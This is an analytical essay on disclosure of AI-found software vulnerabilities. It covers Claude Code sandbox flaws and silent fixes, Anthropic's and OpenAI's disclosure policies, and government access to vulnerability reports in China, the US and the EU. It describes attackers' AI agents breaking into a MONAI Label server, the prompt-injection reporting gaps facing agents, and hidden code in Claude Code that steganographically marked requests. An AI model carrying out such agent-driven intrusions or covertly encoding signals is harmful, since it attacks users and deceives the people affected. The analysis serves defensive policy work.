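When Guan asked for an identifier for Claude Code after the first report, Anthropic answered that the root cause was in the library. That was a fair reading of the CVE rule on shared libraries, but it was little help to users, because someone searching for security problems in Claude Code would not have found a record that listed only the library. The record's severity score of 1.8 also seems too low for a setting that did the opposite of what was documented.

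Anthropic had some reason to stay quiet until most copies of Claude Code had updated themselves, as it did with the DNS flaw. But it had already committed the null-byte fix to public code on 27 March, four days before the release, so anyone who read the changes could have worked out the flaw. Updating also doesn't secure a password that leaked in January. Users who had relied on the sandbox still needed to check their logs and change their keys, and an advisory after the updates would have told them so.

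People outside Anthropic told users about the flaws. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026) reached Thai readers on 21 May, 51 days after the fix. A monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, had logged the flaws a day earlier in *Claude Code AI Sandbox Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Developer Data* (2026), with an AI-written summary. National CERTs depend on vendors' advisories for much of what they pass on, so when a vendor fixes a flaw silently, CERTs have to work from researchers' blogs and news reports.

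### More reports than maintainers can handle

Guan's reports went to a company with a paid security team, but many of the flaws AI now finds are in open-source projects with a few maintainers, some of them volunteers.

By mid-September 2026, 67,000 CVE records had been published, which implies about 95,000 for the whole year if the pace holds. The numbers in CVE identifiers overstate the count because CNAs don't use every number they reserve. A record published on 20 November is CVE-2026-133968, although at the September pace only about 84,000 records would have been published by then. AI explains only part of the growth, which also includes thousands of records for the Linux kernel.

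Anthropic's figures show more directly what AI has added. The company uses its Claude models to search open-source software and keeps a public count of the results. It gave these totals for the year to 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Reports to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
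| Reports to maintainers without the same review | 3,225 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws that maintainers patched | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a candidate as "every distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis", so the first figure includes many guesses. The later figures are more worrying. Maintainers of 680 projects received 5,087 reports and had patched about 12% of the flaws. That share should rise, since many of the reports were recent and patches take time. But the firms had also confirmed some 4,100 findings that maintainers had not yet received. Some of these will be duplicates or bugs that nobody intends to fix. Anthropic attributes much of the rest to a lack of capacity, which leaves it with many undisclosed vulnerabilities in other people's software.

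Attackers can act before these steps are complete. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, gave its own testing agent 37 recently published vulnerabilities, each in a working copy of the affected software, with a web address and a one-line hint, and the agent exploited 33. CISA listed attacks on SmarterMail four weeks after the advisory. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, said that in October 2026 the company's decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the web programming language PHP, four days before the flaws became public.

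Few vulnerabilities are known to have been exploited. The security company Expel looked at ten AI products and found clear evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of their CVEs, counting published demonstrations as well as real attacks. A maintainer with 50 reports and one free weekend therefore mainly needs to know which two or three to fix first.

### MONAI Label

Attackers can also use agents to find vulnerabilities that nobody has reported. MONAI Label is an open-source server on which research teams label medical scans. In September 2026 somebody instructed a set of AI agents to "obtain shell access", or control of the command line, on several university servers in East Asia. The agents ran on Cairn, an open-source framework for testing a network's defences. Amazon found the operator's control panel on the open internet without a password and could read the whole history.

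*Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) describes a hacking campaign that used AI agents and mostly failed. The agents spent about 16 hours and 148 steps on one university's database and tried more than 30,000 password combinations on another server. Then they found a server running MONAI Label that accepted uploads. It let the uploader choose a file's name and did not check that the file stayed in the upload folder. About 11 minutes after they started mapping the program, the agents were writing files anywhere the server's account allowed.

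The attackers did not yet control the machine. In a later session, they planted a file that Python runs whenever it starts, then triggered a training job that started Python and gave them full control, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026). A "zero-day" is a flaw that attackers use before the vendor has a fix. Amazon called this flaw a zero-day because no fix, advisory or earlier mention of it existed, according to Greig's *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (2026). An agent might have drawn on something Amazon missed, but that seems unlikely.

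Amazon linked the operator to China with moderate confidence, based on prompts in Simplified Chinese, the time zone and the choice of targets. It did not establish that a government was involved.

The path-checking mistake was an old and simple one, and MONAI Label shipped with logins turned off. The patching went slowly:

- **10 September:** Amazon finds the control panel.
- **19 October:** The maintainers add a fix to the public source code.
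- **20 November:** Amazon publishes its report, and MITRE publishes a CVE record with a score of 9.8.
- **21 November:** Users still have no fixed version to install.
- **23 November:** CISA lists the flaw as exploited and gives federal agencies three days.

A release followed within days. Intruder's *CVE-2026-133968* (2026) gives the fixed version as 0.8.6, while Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026) recommended 0.8.8 by 26 November. For the month before the release, anyone who read the source code could see the flaw, but a hospital researcher who installed the program in the usual way could not get the repair. The maintainers knew how to fix the bug but were slow to package and release the fix, and an AI that writes patches would not have solved that.

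### How Anthropic and OpenAI disclose what their models find

Anthropic and OpenAI both have policies for reporting flaws in other people's software. Anthropic's is *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers the same topics but gives fewer numbers.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 days for the rest; 90 days for reports made before 1 January 2027 | None; usually waits for the maintainer's consent |
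| Human check | A security researcher "generally" confirms each finding | A security engineer reviews each report |
| Attackers already use the flaw | 7 days, with 7 more on request | May publish without consent |
| Nobody replies | Goes to an outside coordinator after 15 days, publishes at the deadline | May publish, or tell a CERT or another third party |
| Other exceptions | 14 extra days if a fix is under way; more for complex or widespread flaws | Legal duties, protection of users, lack of diligence by the vendor |

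Anthropic's deadlines look harsh given its own patch figures. If maintainers have fixed 12% of what they received under a 90-day policy, a 30-day policy could make many unpatched flaws public. Anthropic's best defence is the MONAI Label case, because secrecy protects nobody from attackers whose agents can find a flaw in 11 minutes. This argument is strongest for shallow bugs in exposed programs. A flaw that took a leading model days to find, in a library that few people attack, can probably stay secret for longer, but the policy does not distinguish between these two kinds of flaw.

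The short deadline makes more sense for flaws that attackers already use. The maintainers of MONAI Label knew about their flaw by 19 October at the latest. Under Anthropic's rule, the public would have learned of it by 2 November, over two weeks before it did, and administrators could have turned on logins in the meantime.

OpenAI's approach is gentler on maintainers, but it lets a vendor leave a flaw unfixed for as long as OpenAI tolerates the delay. It is also harder to check, because OpenAI sets no deadline. With Anthropic, by contrast, VulnCheck could point out in June 2026 that ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without Anthropic revealing them.

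Anthropic's dashboard also lets outsiders check that the company has not changed a finding since publishing its hash, a short code computed from the finding's details. Anthropic later releases the details, so anyone can recompute the hash and compare the two. A matching hash does not prove that the finding was correct or that Anthropic listed everything it found.

The human check is weaker in practice than the policy suggests. About 63% of Anthropic's reports went out without the outside firms' review, and the company warns that these reports "may contain false positives". Some went to maintainers who had asked for raw findings, and Anthropic's own staff may have looked at the rest.

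Anthropic also gives itself more time than it gives others. In its rules for outside researchers, it asks them to reveal nothing about a flaw in its products "until you have received written confirmation from us", and that request has no deadline. A maintainer who receives a report from Anthropic in January 2027 will get 30 or 45 days. OpenAI asks researchers to stay silent while it works on a fix, which is closer to how it treats other vendors.

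### What the PHP2Shell study tested

If AI produces reports faster than people can check them, maintainers need a way to tell which ones have good evidence. Syed and Khan (2026), in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure*, propose a system that blocks a disclosure unless the evidence, the human approval, the recipients and the text all belong to the same version of the case. If someone approves an advisory for the vendor and an agent then adds another recipient, or the evidence changes, the approval lapses and a person has to review the disclosure again.

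Their strictest standard of evidence is a comparison that independent organisations carry out:

D = V and not N and not F

V means the attack works on the vulnerable version, N means a harmless input produces the same signal, and F means the attack still works on the fixed version. A crash that also happens with harmless input fails the test, which would exclude many speculative AI reports. The standard needs adapting for prompt injection, because one failed attempt on the fixed version is weak evidence of a fix when the attack works only sometimes.

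Syed and Khan ran their system on 675 invented cases. It accepted all 25 valid ones and rejected all 650 invalid ones. When they removed one safeguard at a time, between 25 and 75 invalid cases got through. The most got through when they removed the comparison with harmless inputs and fixed versions.

A perfect score on this test mainly shows that the program follows its instructions, because the researchers wrote both the scenarios and the rules that sort them, and the cases are 25 near-copies of each of 27 scenarios. The researchers used no real vulnerabilities and no AI model, and they say the test does not show faster disclosure or fewer attacks.

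Syed and Khan use PHP2Shell only as an illustration after the fact. Researchers had used AI to help find the flaws, and PHP's maintainers fixed them on 21 October 2026 without using the proposed system. Syed and Khan caution that the early attack attempts don't prove the attackers had AI. They also note that an old process may keep running with the flaw after an administrator installs the patched PHP package, so a server can have the right version installed and still be exposed.

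### Which remedies help, and whom

**AI triage** addresses the bottleneck in Anthropic's reporting, which the company says is human review. Assessments of the raw findings differ. Outside firms confirmed 94% of the Claude findings they reviewed, but Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, found many false positives, especially in C and C++ code, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. These results can both be true, since Anthropic puts severe findings first in the queue and its 94% includes bugs that maintainers may decline to fix. An AI reviewer that has to reproduce each attack, as AWS's agent did, would be more convincing than one that only gives an opinion. It would need protection against prompt injection, as would an agent working on NVD records.

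**Automatic patches** save maintainers some work. Anthropic includes a suggested patch where it can and labels its source. Someone still has to check whether the patch breaks anything and then publish a release, and MONAI Label stalled at the release step. A narrow patch can also leave a neighbouring flaw unfixed, as the first sandbox fix did.

**Temporary shields** are the quickest of the four because they don't depend on the maintainer. MONAI Label's users could block outside access with a firewall and switch on logins the day they heard of the flaw. Cloudflare recommends layered defences that limit an intruder's movements while flaws remain unpatched. It sells such defences, but the advice is sound. But users can only shield themselves from a flaw they know about, so silent fixes and long embargoes take this option away.

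**Limits on low-quality reports** save maintainers time but may block some good ones. The curl project ended its bug bounty in January 2026, which removed the reward for submitting plausible but worthless reports. Anthropic promises to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large number of findings, except for flaws that attackers already use. Agreeing on a pace seems better than a cap based on reputation, which would mostly shut out newcomers and people who write in a second language.

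Maintainers outside the United States benefit most from help that they can use without being anyone's customer. Reproduction steps, a suggested patch and an agreed pace are as useful in Nairobi as in San Francisco. Access to the models is less even. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos, its strongest vulnerability-finding model at the time. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that Anthropic has since loosened the rules on sharing findings, but outsiders still depend on a partner deciding to share. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so a maintainer in Hangzhou who receives a patch that Claude wrote cannot ask Claude to explain it and has to rely on a test that runs on an ordinary computer.

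## Which governments learn of a flaw before it is patched

While a vendor works on a fix for a flaw, the few people who know how to exploit it may include government employees. Singapore's cyber agency coordinated the disclosure of the SmarterMail flaw, so it knew about the flaw about six months before the public did. The finder worked for a technical agency of the country's defence ministry. There is no public evidence that anyone in Singapore misused the flaw, and the cyber agency's involvement helped to get it fixed.

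But an attacker can use the same report that helps an engineer repair a flaw. A government that receives such reports and also employs hackers will be tempted to use them. The United States faces this temptation as well as China. DeSombre Bernsen (2025), in *Crash (exploit) and burn*, calls zero-days a "strategic resource" in the competition between the two countries, and asks whether the American supply is good enough for the operations Washington might want to run.

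An early report is more useful to an intelligence agency the longer the flaw stays unpatched. Cary and Del Rosso cite an average of nine days between report and patch in 2018 and 2019, which would give an agency that learned of the flaw on the second day a head start of one week. If the vendor takes 90 days, the head start is 88 days. Flaws in AI agents may be especially attractive to intelligence agencies because of the access these systems have.

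### China's two-day rule

In July 2021 China's industry ministry, its police ministry and its internet regulator jointly issued rules on vulnerabilities in "network products", which include both hardware and software. They took effect that September. The lawyers Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, set out what a company has to do when it learns of a vulnerability in something it makes:

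1. It checks the report immediately and starts work on a fix.
2. Within two days, it files the vulnerability with NVDB, the industry ministry's platform.
3. If the fault lies in a component from another supplier, it tells that supplier.
4. It warns customers who need to act, and helps them if necessary.

Cary and Del Rosso say only that NVDB passes the report to the police ministry and CNCERT "at some point" afterwards.

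The rules also bar researchers from publishing a vulnerability until the vendor has dealt with it. If they think the public needs to know sooner, they must assess the case with the vendor and report it to the industry and police ministries, which then handle publication. Researchers may not exaggerate a risk, release tools made for attacks, or publish during major national events without police approval. They may not give undisclosed details to anyone abroad except the product's vendor. A vendor that refuses to correct a breach of the rules can be fined 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000).

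Commentators disagree about who must report flaws to the Chinese government. The security writer Schneier wrote in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021) that "anyone in China who finds a vulnerability must tell the government". Duan and Xie write that the two-day duty applies only to companies that provide the product. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, also includes network operators, and Cary and Del Rosso write that the duty also covers flaws in products a company only uses.

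Duan and Xie read the rules as allowing a programmer in Shenzhen who finds a flaw in Claude Code to report it to Anthropic alone. The rules would only encourage the programmer to report it to the state as well, and suggest four places to do so, including CNNVD, the Ministry of State Security's database.

The Log4j case suggests that the authorities expect more than this reading requires. Log4j is a free logging tool, maintained by the American nonprofit Apache and included in a huge number of programs. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found that an attacker could take over a server by getting it to log a single line of text. The engineer told Apache on 24 November, as coordinated disclosure requires. The industry ministry reportedly heard about the flaw on 9 December, around the time the public did. Later that month it suspended Alibaba Cloud from a threat information-sharing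 partnership for six months.

Log4j was not Alibaba's product, so the two-day rule may not have applied. That could explain why the ministry suspended a partnership instead of imposing a fine. Still, other Chinese companies probably concluded that they should tell the ministry early about flaws in foreign software too.

### China's reasons for collecting reports

The rules officially aim to ensure that vendors patch vulnerabilities and release the patches promptly, according to a summary by Mok (2021) in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*. This aim is sensible because many companies are slow to fix their products, and a regulator that knows about a flaw can press them to act. The ban on selling vulnerabilities also has a defensive purpose. Schneier argued that it "just blocks the cyber-arms trade" and leaves researchers free to warn vendors,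 even foreign ones.

Cary and Del Rosso are generally critical, but they accept that NVDB probably helps Chinese defenders. If security companies can read its reports, they can write rules that detect an attack before a patch exists, though Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that the companies have this access. NVDB's section for mobile apps also has a team that helps companies fix flaws.

The study's main argument against the defensive explanation is that a government can't do much with a report in nine days. This argument is less convincing when a fix takes longer, as it did for MONAI Label and may for a prompt injection, because users who are warned early can protect themselves until it is ready.

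A government that collects reports for legitimate reasons can still use them for other purposes. Margin Research's *China's Cyber Laws and Regulations* points to the National Intelligence Law, which obliges citizens and organisations to assist intelligence work. An intelligence officer could therefore get a report from a company or another ministry without relying on the vulnerability rules.

### Who else in China can see the reports

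Cary and Del Rosso traced the reports by reading regulations, procurement documents and lists of member companies, some of them in archived copies of Chinese websites. The partners that receive vulnerabilities through CNCERT's database, CNVD, are supposed to build protection for their customers. They include the Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security; Beijing Topsec, a military contractor linked to the hack of the American insurer Anthem; and a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that researches "attack and defense" in long-running hacking campaigns.

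Of 103 companies on NVDB's membership lists, 48 also supply vulnerabilities to CNNVD, the intelligence ministry's database. CNNVD had 15 partner companies in 2016 and 151 in 2023, and it sets quotas for them by tier. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 vulnerabilities a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso added up the minimums for all the tiers and calculated that the ministry should receive at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year.

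The ministry would therefore learn of many flaws even without the two-day rule. The rule adds flaws that vendors find in their own products or hear about privately, which outside researchers might never have submitted.

Cary told The Record that an American equivalent would be to make companies disclose vulnerabilities to CISA and then tell the CIA and the NSA to work with CISA on the database. The comparison fairly describes who has access, but it doesn't establish that Chinese hackers have used a particular report.

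The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), which states as fact that the intelligence ministry exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the government. The most direct public evidence for something like this comes from leaked files of i-Soon, a Chinese company that sold hacking services to the state. In one chat, employees discussed a request to the police ministry for zero-days from the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, according to Insurance Journal (2025). DeSombre Bernsen, who studied the logs, called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. But contestants found those flaws, so the chat is little evidence of what happens to reports that vendors file with NVDB.

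### What the CNNVD delays show

Recorded Future's 2017 study of CNNVD is often cited as evidence that Chinese intelligence gets early use of vulnerabilities. It compared 17,940 vulnerabilities that both CNNVD and the American NVD listed over two years. It picked out 268 that NVD listed within six days of disclosure but CNNVD listed only after more than 28 days.

About 43% of these outliers had high severity scores, compared with about a third of all vulnerabilities. Within some batches, too, the more serious flaws were listed later. When Cisco announced several flaws on one day in April 2017, CNNVD listed the mild ones after 42 days and the more serious ones after 148. Recorded Future found no extra information in the later entries, which is evidence against the innocent explanation that serious flaws take longer to write up.

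A second part of the study is weaker than it looks. Recorded Future found that NVD had listed 31 of 32 vulnerabilities exploited by Chinese hacking groups' malware before CNNVD did. It thought this was almost impossible by chance, since CNNVD was normally first 43% of the time. But CNNVD had listed 30 of the 32 within six days, well under its average of 13. NVD was faster because it hurries to list important vulnerabilities.

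The study's comparison group also gives little reason to think that CNNVD treated vulnerabilities used by Chinese hackers differently. Of 13 vulnerabilities exploited by the Equation Group, hackers linked to the NSA, NVD listed 11 first and CNNVD listed two first. CNNVD was also first for one of the 32 vulnerabilities used by Chinese hackers. If those three were distributed at random among all 45 vulnerabilities, at least two would fall in the American group about one time in five.

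The study also concerns vulnerabilities that were already public. One was a flaw in Microsoft Office that a suspected Chinese group was exploiting while CNNVD waited 57 days to list it. Microsoft had already released a patch, so the delay could only have kept readers of the Chinese database from learning about the flaw. If the intelligence ministry caused the delay, it was willing to leave users in its own country exposed. That would be troubling, but the case doesn't show what the ministry does with secret reports.

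The dates that CNNVD altered are stronger evidence. Recorded Future's *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence* reports that by early 2018 CNNVD had changed the dates of 267 of the 268 outliers, by 57 days on average. CNNVD had also changed the dates of 72 of 75 newer outliers, but not those of a sample of ordinary entries. Recorded Future had not published the full list of outliers, so somebody at CNNVD must have searched for the embarrassing entries and changed their dates.

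Recorded Future considers this an implicit confession that the ministry was evaluating vulnerabilities for use in spying. It is strong evidence of a cover-up. But a foreign company had publicly accused the officials of delay, and they might have hidden the delays even if poor management had caused them.

Counts of attacks don't settle whether the rules supply Chinese hackers with flaws either. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and called the new rules a likely cause, according to Cary and Del Rosso. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* later reported a fall, from twelve Chinese zero-days in 2023 to five in 2024 and ten in part of 2025, out of 104 found worldwide in that period. It suggested that China was saving zero-days for a crisis, though it acknowledged that researchers don't see every attack. The counts can't be used to test whether the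 rules help Chinese hackers if a rise and a fall are both taken as evidence that they do.

Nobody has publicly traced a vulnerability from a mandatory NVDB report to an attack, but it is still reasonable to infer that China's spies get early access to reported vulnerabilities.

### How the United States decides what to keep

American agencies also find vulnerabilities and keep some of them secret. They decide which ones through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. An agency that finds or acquires a vulnerability unknown to the public submits it to a board. The members include the NSA, the CIA and the Pentagon, but also the Commerce, Treasury and Energy departments, which have more reason to want vulnerabilities fixed. The board weighs how useful the vulnerability is for intelligence against how much harm it could do if someone else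 found it. If the board chooses disclosure, the government aims to tell the vendor within seven business days.

The charter favours disclosure by default, but outsiders can't easily tell how often the board follows that default. The NSA serves as the secretariat, and individual decisions are secret. An unclassified report for the 2023 financial year stated that the government had disclosed 39 vulnerabilities. Ten of these had already been reviewed in an earlier year, when the government presumably decided to withhold them. The report did not give the number that agencies were still withholding, so outsiders can't calculate the share disclosed.

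A vulnerability that a government keeps secret can be stolen and used against the public. The NSA reportedly exploited a Windows flaw for about five years with a tool called EternalBlue. It told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that somebody had stolen its tools, and Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. Thieves published the attack code in April, and in May the WannaCry worm used it to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. The charter followed six months later.

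The charter's exceptions to the process include the "misuse of available device features", which could matter for AI agents. An agency that had found a reliable prompt injection could argue that the injection misuses a feature, because the agent is supposed to read text and act on it, and therefore does not have to be submitted to the board. There is no evidence that an agency has made this argument, but vendors make a similar one when they say that such abuse is inherent in the product.

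The American system does better than CNNVD by the same standard, but it still falls short. It has written rules, members with an interest in defence, and some published figures. Recorded Future describes it as "designed to be transparent", which overstates its openness because its outcomes are mostly secret.

### Gold Eagle

The equities process covers vulnerabilities that the government finds or acquires. In 2026 the United States also set up a clearinghouse where companies can send theirs. President Trump ordered it in June, according to Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), and the White House launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle. It is meant to collect the vulnerabilities that AI models find, remove duplicates, check which are real and help get the worst ones patched.

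Participation is voluntary, and Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Open-source organisations are taking part, and SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that Anthropic was expected to join them.

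The White House has said reports will arrive through VINCE, the system CERT/CC already uses to coordinate disclosures. CISA's guidance differs slightly, asking people to keep using VINCE for ordinary reports and describing Gold Eagle as a tool for handling AI-generated reports in bulk, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

It is less clear who can read the reports. The executive order lists the director of the NSA among the clearinghouse's members, along with the National Cyber Director and the heads of the Treasury, the Pentagon, Homeland Security and CISA, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*. The director's membership does not mean that NSA hackers can search the database, but when Gold Eagle opened, the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data or which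 agency would run the platform day to day.

Critics of China's system would probably not accept such an arrangement from Beijing on trust. The important difference is that American companies can decline to take part. That difference could shrink if Gold Eagle became a condition of government contracts, or if companies felt unable to refuse. Publishing a list of who has access and banning the offensive use of submitted reports would address most of the concern.

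Experts interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive a month after the launch worried more about competence. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security said CERT/CC doesn't have enough analysts for a programme this size, and that Treasury lacks the relationships with researchers that CERT/CC and CISA have built over decades. Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor saw no need for the programme and wanted CISA restaffed. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard thought few people would report vulnerabilities to the programme first, but said the government has a useful role in telling people about a vulnerability and what to do about it.

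Moussouris also pointed out that a central store of unpatched vulnerabilities is a tempting target, since a thief could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". The same is true of NVDB. A government that collects reports only for defense still has to keep its rivals' spies out of the database, and even the NSA failed to keep EternalBlue secret.

Companies may choose not to take part in Gold Eagle. Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration agency, told GovCIO Media & Research that industry participation could be one of its biggest challenges (*Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*). IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and Chainguard have each started their own coordination projects, so companies have alternatives.

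### The EU's 24-hour notice

From 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also makes companies report vulnerabilities to governments, but only when attackers are already using them. A manufacturer that learns of such attacks has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. It must send a final report within 14 days of having a fix.

The notice goes through a shared platform to the EU agency ENISA and to one national response team, normally in the country where the company has its main European base. That team passes it to its counterparts in the other EU countries where the product is sold. An American company with its European headquarters in Dublin would therefore report first to the Irish team, which might soon share the details with many other national teams.

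In 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the act, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that governments could misuse the reports for spying, and that a database of unpatched vulnerabilities would attract thieves. The final law addresses these concerns mainly by limiting who receives the details. The national team that first receives a report can delay sharing its details for security reasons, such as an ongoing coordinated disclosure. In the most sensitive cases, even ENISA initially gets only general information. But these safeguards depend on the first team's judgement, and do little if its own government wants the vulnerability.

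Limiting the reporting duty to exploited vulnerabilities is a better safeguard. Attackers already know about these flaws, so telling a defender adds less risk and may stop attacks in progress. Most vulnerabilities are never exploited, so developers don't have to report them under this rule.

The limit may work poorly for AI agents because the reporting period starts only when the manufacturer becomes aware of reliable evidence of an attack. After a prompt injection, the agent's actions look like the user's own, so the manufacturer may never find out. Manufacturers that keep good logs and investigate strange behaviour will have to report more often than those that don't. The act covers agents that people install, along with the remote processing they need to work, but it mostly leaves out services that run entirely on a company's servers.

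### Microsoft's warnings to security companies

A company can also give governments early knowledge by accident. Since 2008 Microsoft has told selected security companies about vulnerabilities shortly before it releases patches, so their products can block attacks from the day the patches come out. These companies come from many countries, and for years some were Chinese.

At a hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025, a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents within organisations. Microsoft told its partners about the vulnerabilities in stages, on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to the contest's organiser. Attackers began using them on 7 July, a day before the patches came out. The patches were incomplete, and intruders broke into hundreds of organisations. Microsoft attributed some of the attacks to groups linked to the Chinese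 state.

The timing made people suspect that one of the partners had leaked the details. The suspicion is reasonable because Microsoft had expelled a Chinese company from the programme in 2012 for leaking attack code. But the attackers could also have found the flaws themselves or learned about them from someone else who knew of the demonstration. Microsoft has not publicly identified a leak.

In August 2025, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had stopped giving working examples of attacks to partners in countries, including China, that require companies to report vulnerabilities to the government. These partners now get a general written description at the same time as the patch.

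Microsoft based the restriction on a legal duty, which is fairer than basing it on nationality, but doing so assumes that the duty covers Microsoft's products. Duan and Xie read the Chinese rules as not requiring a security company to report a flaw in another company's software. But after what happened to Alibaba Cloud, Microsoft could hardly count on a Chinese partner to stay silent. The restriction now delays protection for the partners' customers, including hospitals and banks in China that run Windows.

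### One agent flaw over 90 days

Suppose a company sells a coding agent in China, the United States and the EU. On day 0 a researcher privately reports a prompt injection that lets a stranger steal files, which all three governments would count as a vulnerability. On day 60 the company learns that attackers are using the flaw, and on day 90 it releases a patch. The table is for a company that follows every rule.

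| Day | China | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No government knows unless the finder tells one | The same, unless an agency had already found the flaw and kept it | The same as in China |
| 2 | The industry ministry knows | No change | No change |
| After day 2 | The police ministry and CNCERT learn of it, then possibly CNVD's partners, including an intelligence office | CERT/CC and Gold Eagle's staff learn of it if the company submits it; access for the NSA is unclear | No change |
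| 61 | No change | No change | ENISA and one national team get an early warning |
| 63 | No change | No change | They get a fuller notice, and other national teams may see it |
| 90 | The public knows | The public knows | The public knows |
| 104 | No change | No change | The final report is due |

The Chinese government has a head start of 88 days. European governments have 29 days, or none if nobody attacks. The American government could have anywhere from zero to 90 days, or more if one of its agencies had found the flaw before the researcher did. If the company also ran a programme like Microsoft's, security companies in several countries might know from about day 76.

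A company that doesn't sell in China, such as Anthropic, has no obvious duty to report flaws there, but it could still trigger a Chinese report unintentionally. Many Western products use open models or libraries from Chinese companies. If the flaw is in one of those, the vendor has to tell the Chinese supplier about it to get it fixed, and the supplier then has two days to tell the ministry. Not telling the supplier would keep the flaw secret but leave everyone else who uses the component exposed.

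Unlike SmarterTools, the vendor of a hosted agent can sometimes block an attack on its own servers within hours, for example by cutting off the address the agent uses to send out files. If it does this before the second day, the report that reaches Beijing describes an attack that no longer works. Beijing still gets a head start on flaws that can be fixed only with a new model or an update on the user's machine.

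## Government warnings about a rival's AI agents

A government that learns of a flaw in a rival country's AI agent can publicise it, for defensive reasons, political reasons or both. On 8 July 2026, NVDB, the vulnerability platform of China's industry ministry, warned about Claude Code. According to Reuters, the warning covered versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 and described a built-in monitoring mechanism that could send users' location and identity-related identifiers to remote servers without the users' consent.

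Anthropic admits that Claude Code contained hidden code. The word "backdoor" is harder to justify, and whether it fits depends on what the code did.

### How Claude Code marked its requests

A Reddit user called LegitMichel777 and a developer called Thereallo, who was checking Claude Code for privacy problems, published the discovery at the end of June. Thereallo's *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (2026) reconstructs the relevant functions from version 2.1.196. According to Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained*, security researcher Adnane Khan then confirmed the behaviour in that version and two earlier ones.

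Claude Code normally sends its requests straight to Anthropic, but users can change a setting to send them through another address, called a gateway. Companies use gateways to control spending and keep logs, and Anthropic recommends them for this. Resellers use them to share paid accounts among many customers. The hidden code ran only if someone had set up a gateway. It then checked three things:

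- whether the computer's time zone was Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi
- whether the gateway's address belonged to one of about 147 listed domains, which included Chinese companies and resellers
- whether the address contained one of 11 keywords linked to Chinese AI companies, such as "deepseek", "moonshot" and "zhipu"

Anthropic had lightly scrambled both lists, so a simple text search of the program would not find them. One keyword, "xaminim", is the company name MiniMax spelled backwards. One listed domain is just "cn". The code matches any address that ends in a listed domain, so that entry covers every gateway under China's national domain, including those of universities and hospitals.

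Claude Code tells the model the date in a sentence that begins "Today's date is". The hidden code encoded the results in this sentence. It wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens if the time zone was Chinese, and chose one of four nearly identical apostrophes based on the two address checks. This is steganography, the hiding of a message inside something that looks ordinary. The table shows the results of applying the published code to some invented setups.

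| Setup | Apostrophe | Date |
|---|---|---|
| No gateway, any country | Ordinary | 2026-06-30 |
| Unlisted company gateway, Jakarta time | Ordinary | 2026-06-30 |
| Reseller at yunwu.ai, Jakarta time | Right single quotation mark | 2026-06-30 |
| Gateway at deepseek-test.example.com, Berlin time | Modifier letter apostrophe | 2026-06-30 |
| University gateway ending in .cn, Shanghai time | Right single quotation mark | 2026/06/30 |
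| Gateway at moonshot.ai, Shanghai time | Modifier letter prime | 2026/06/30 |

Four apostrophes and two date formats make eight combinations, or three bits of information. One combination is the ordinary sentence, which appeared both when there was no gateway and when an unlisted gateway was outside China, so the two cases looked the same.

The request, including the marked sentence, went to the gateway first. If a reseller's gateway forwarded it to Anthropic, Anthropic could see that one of its accounts was probably serving a reseller's customers. If the gateway sent the request to another company's model instead, the marker never reached Anthropic.

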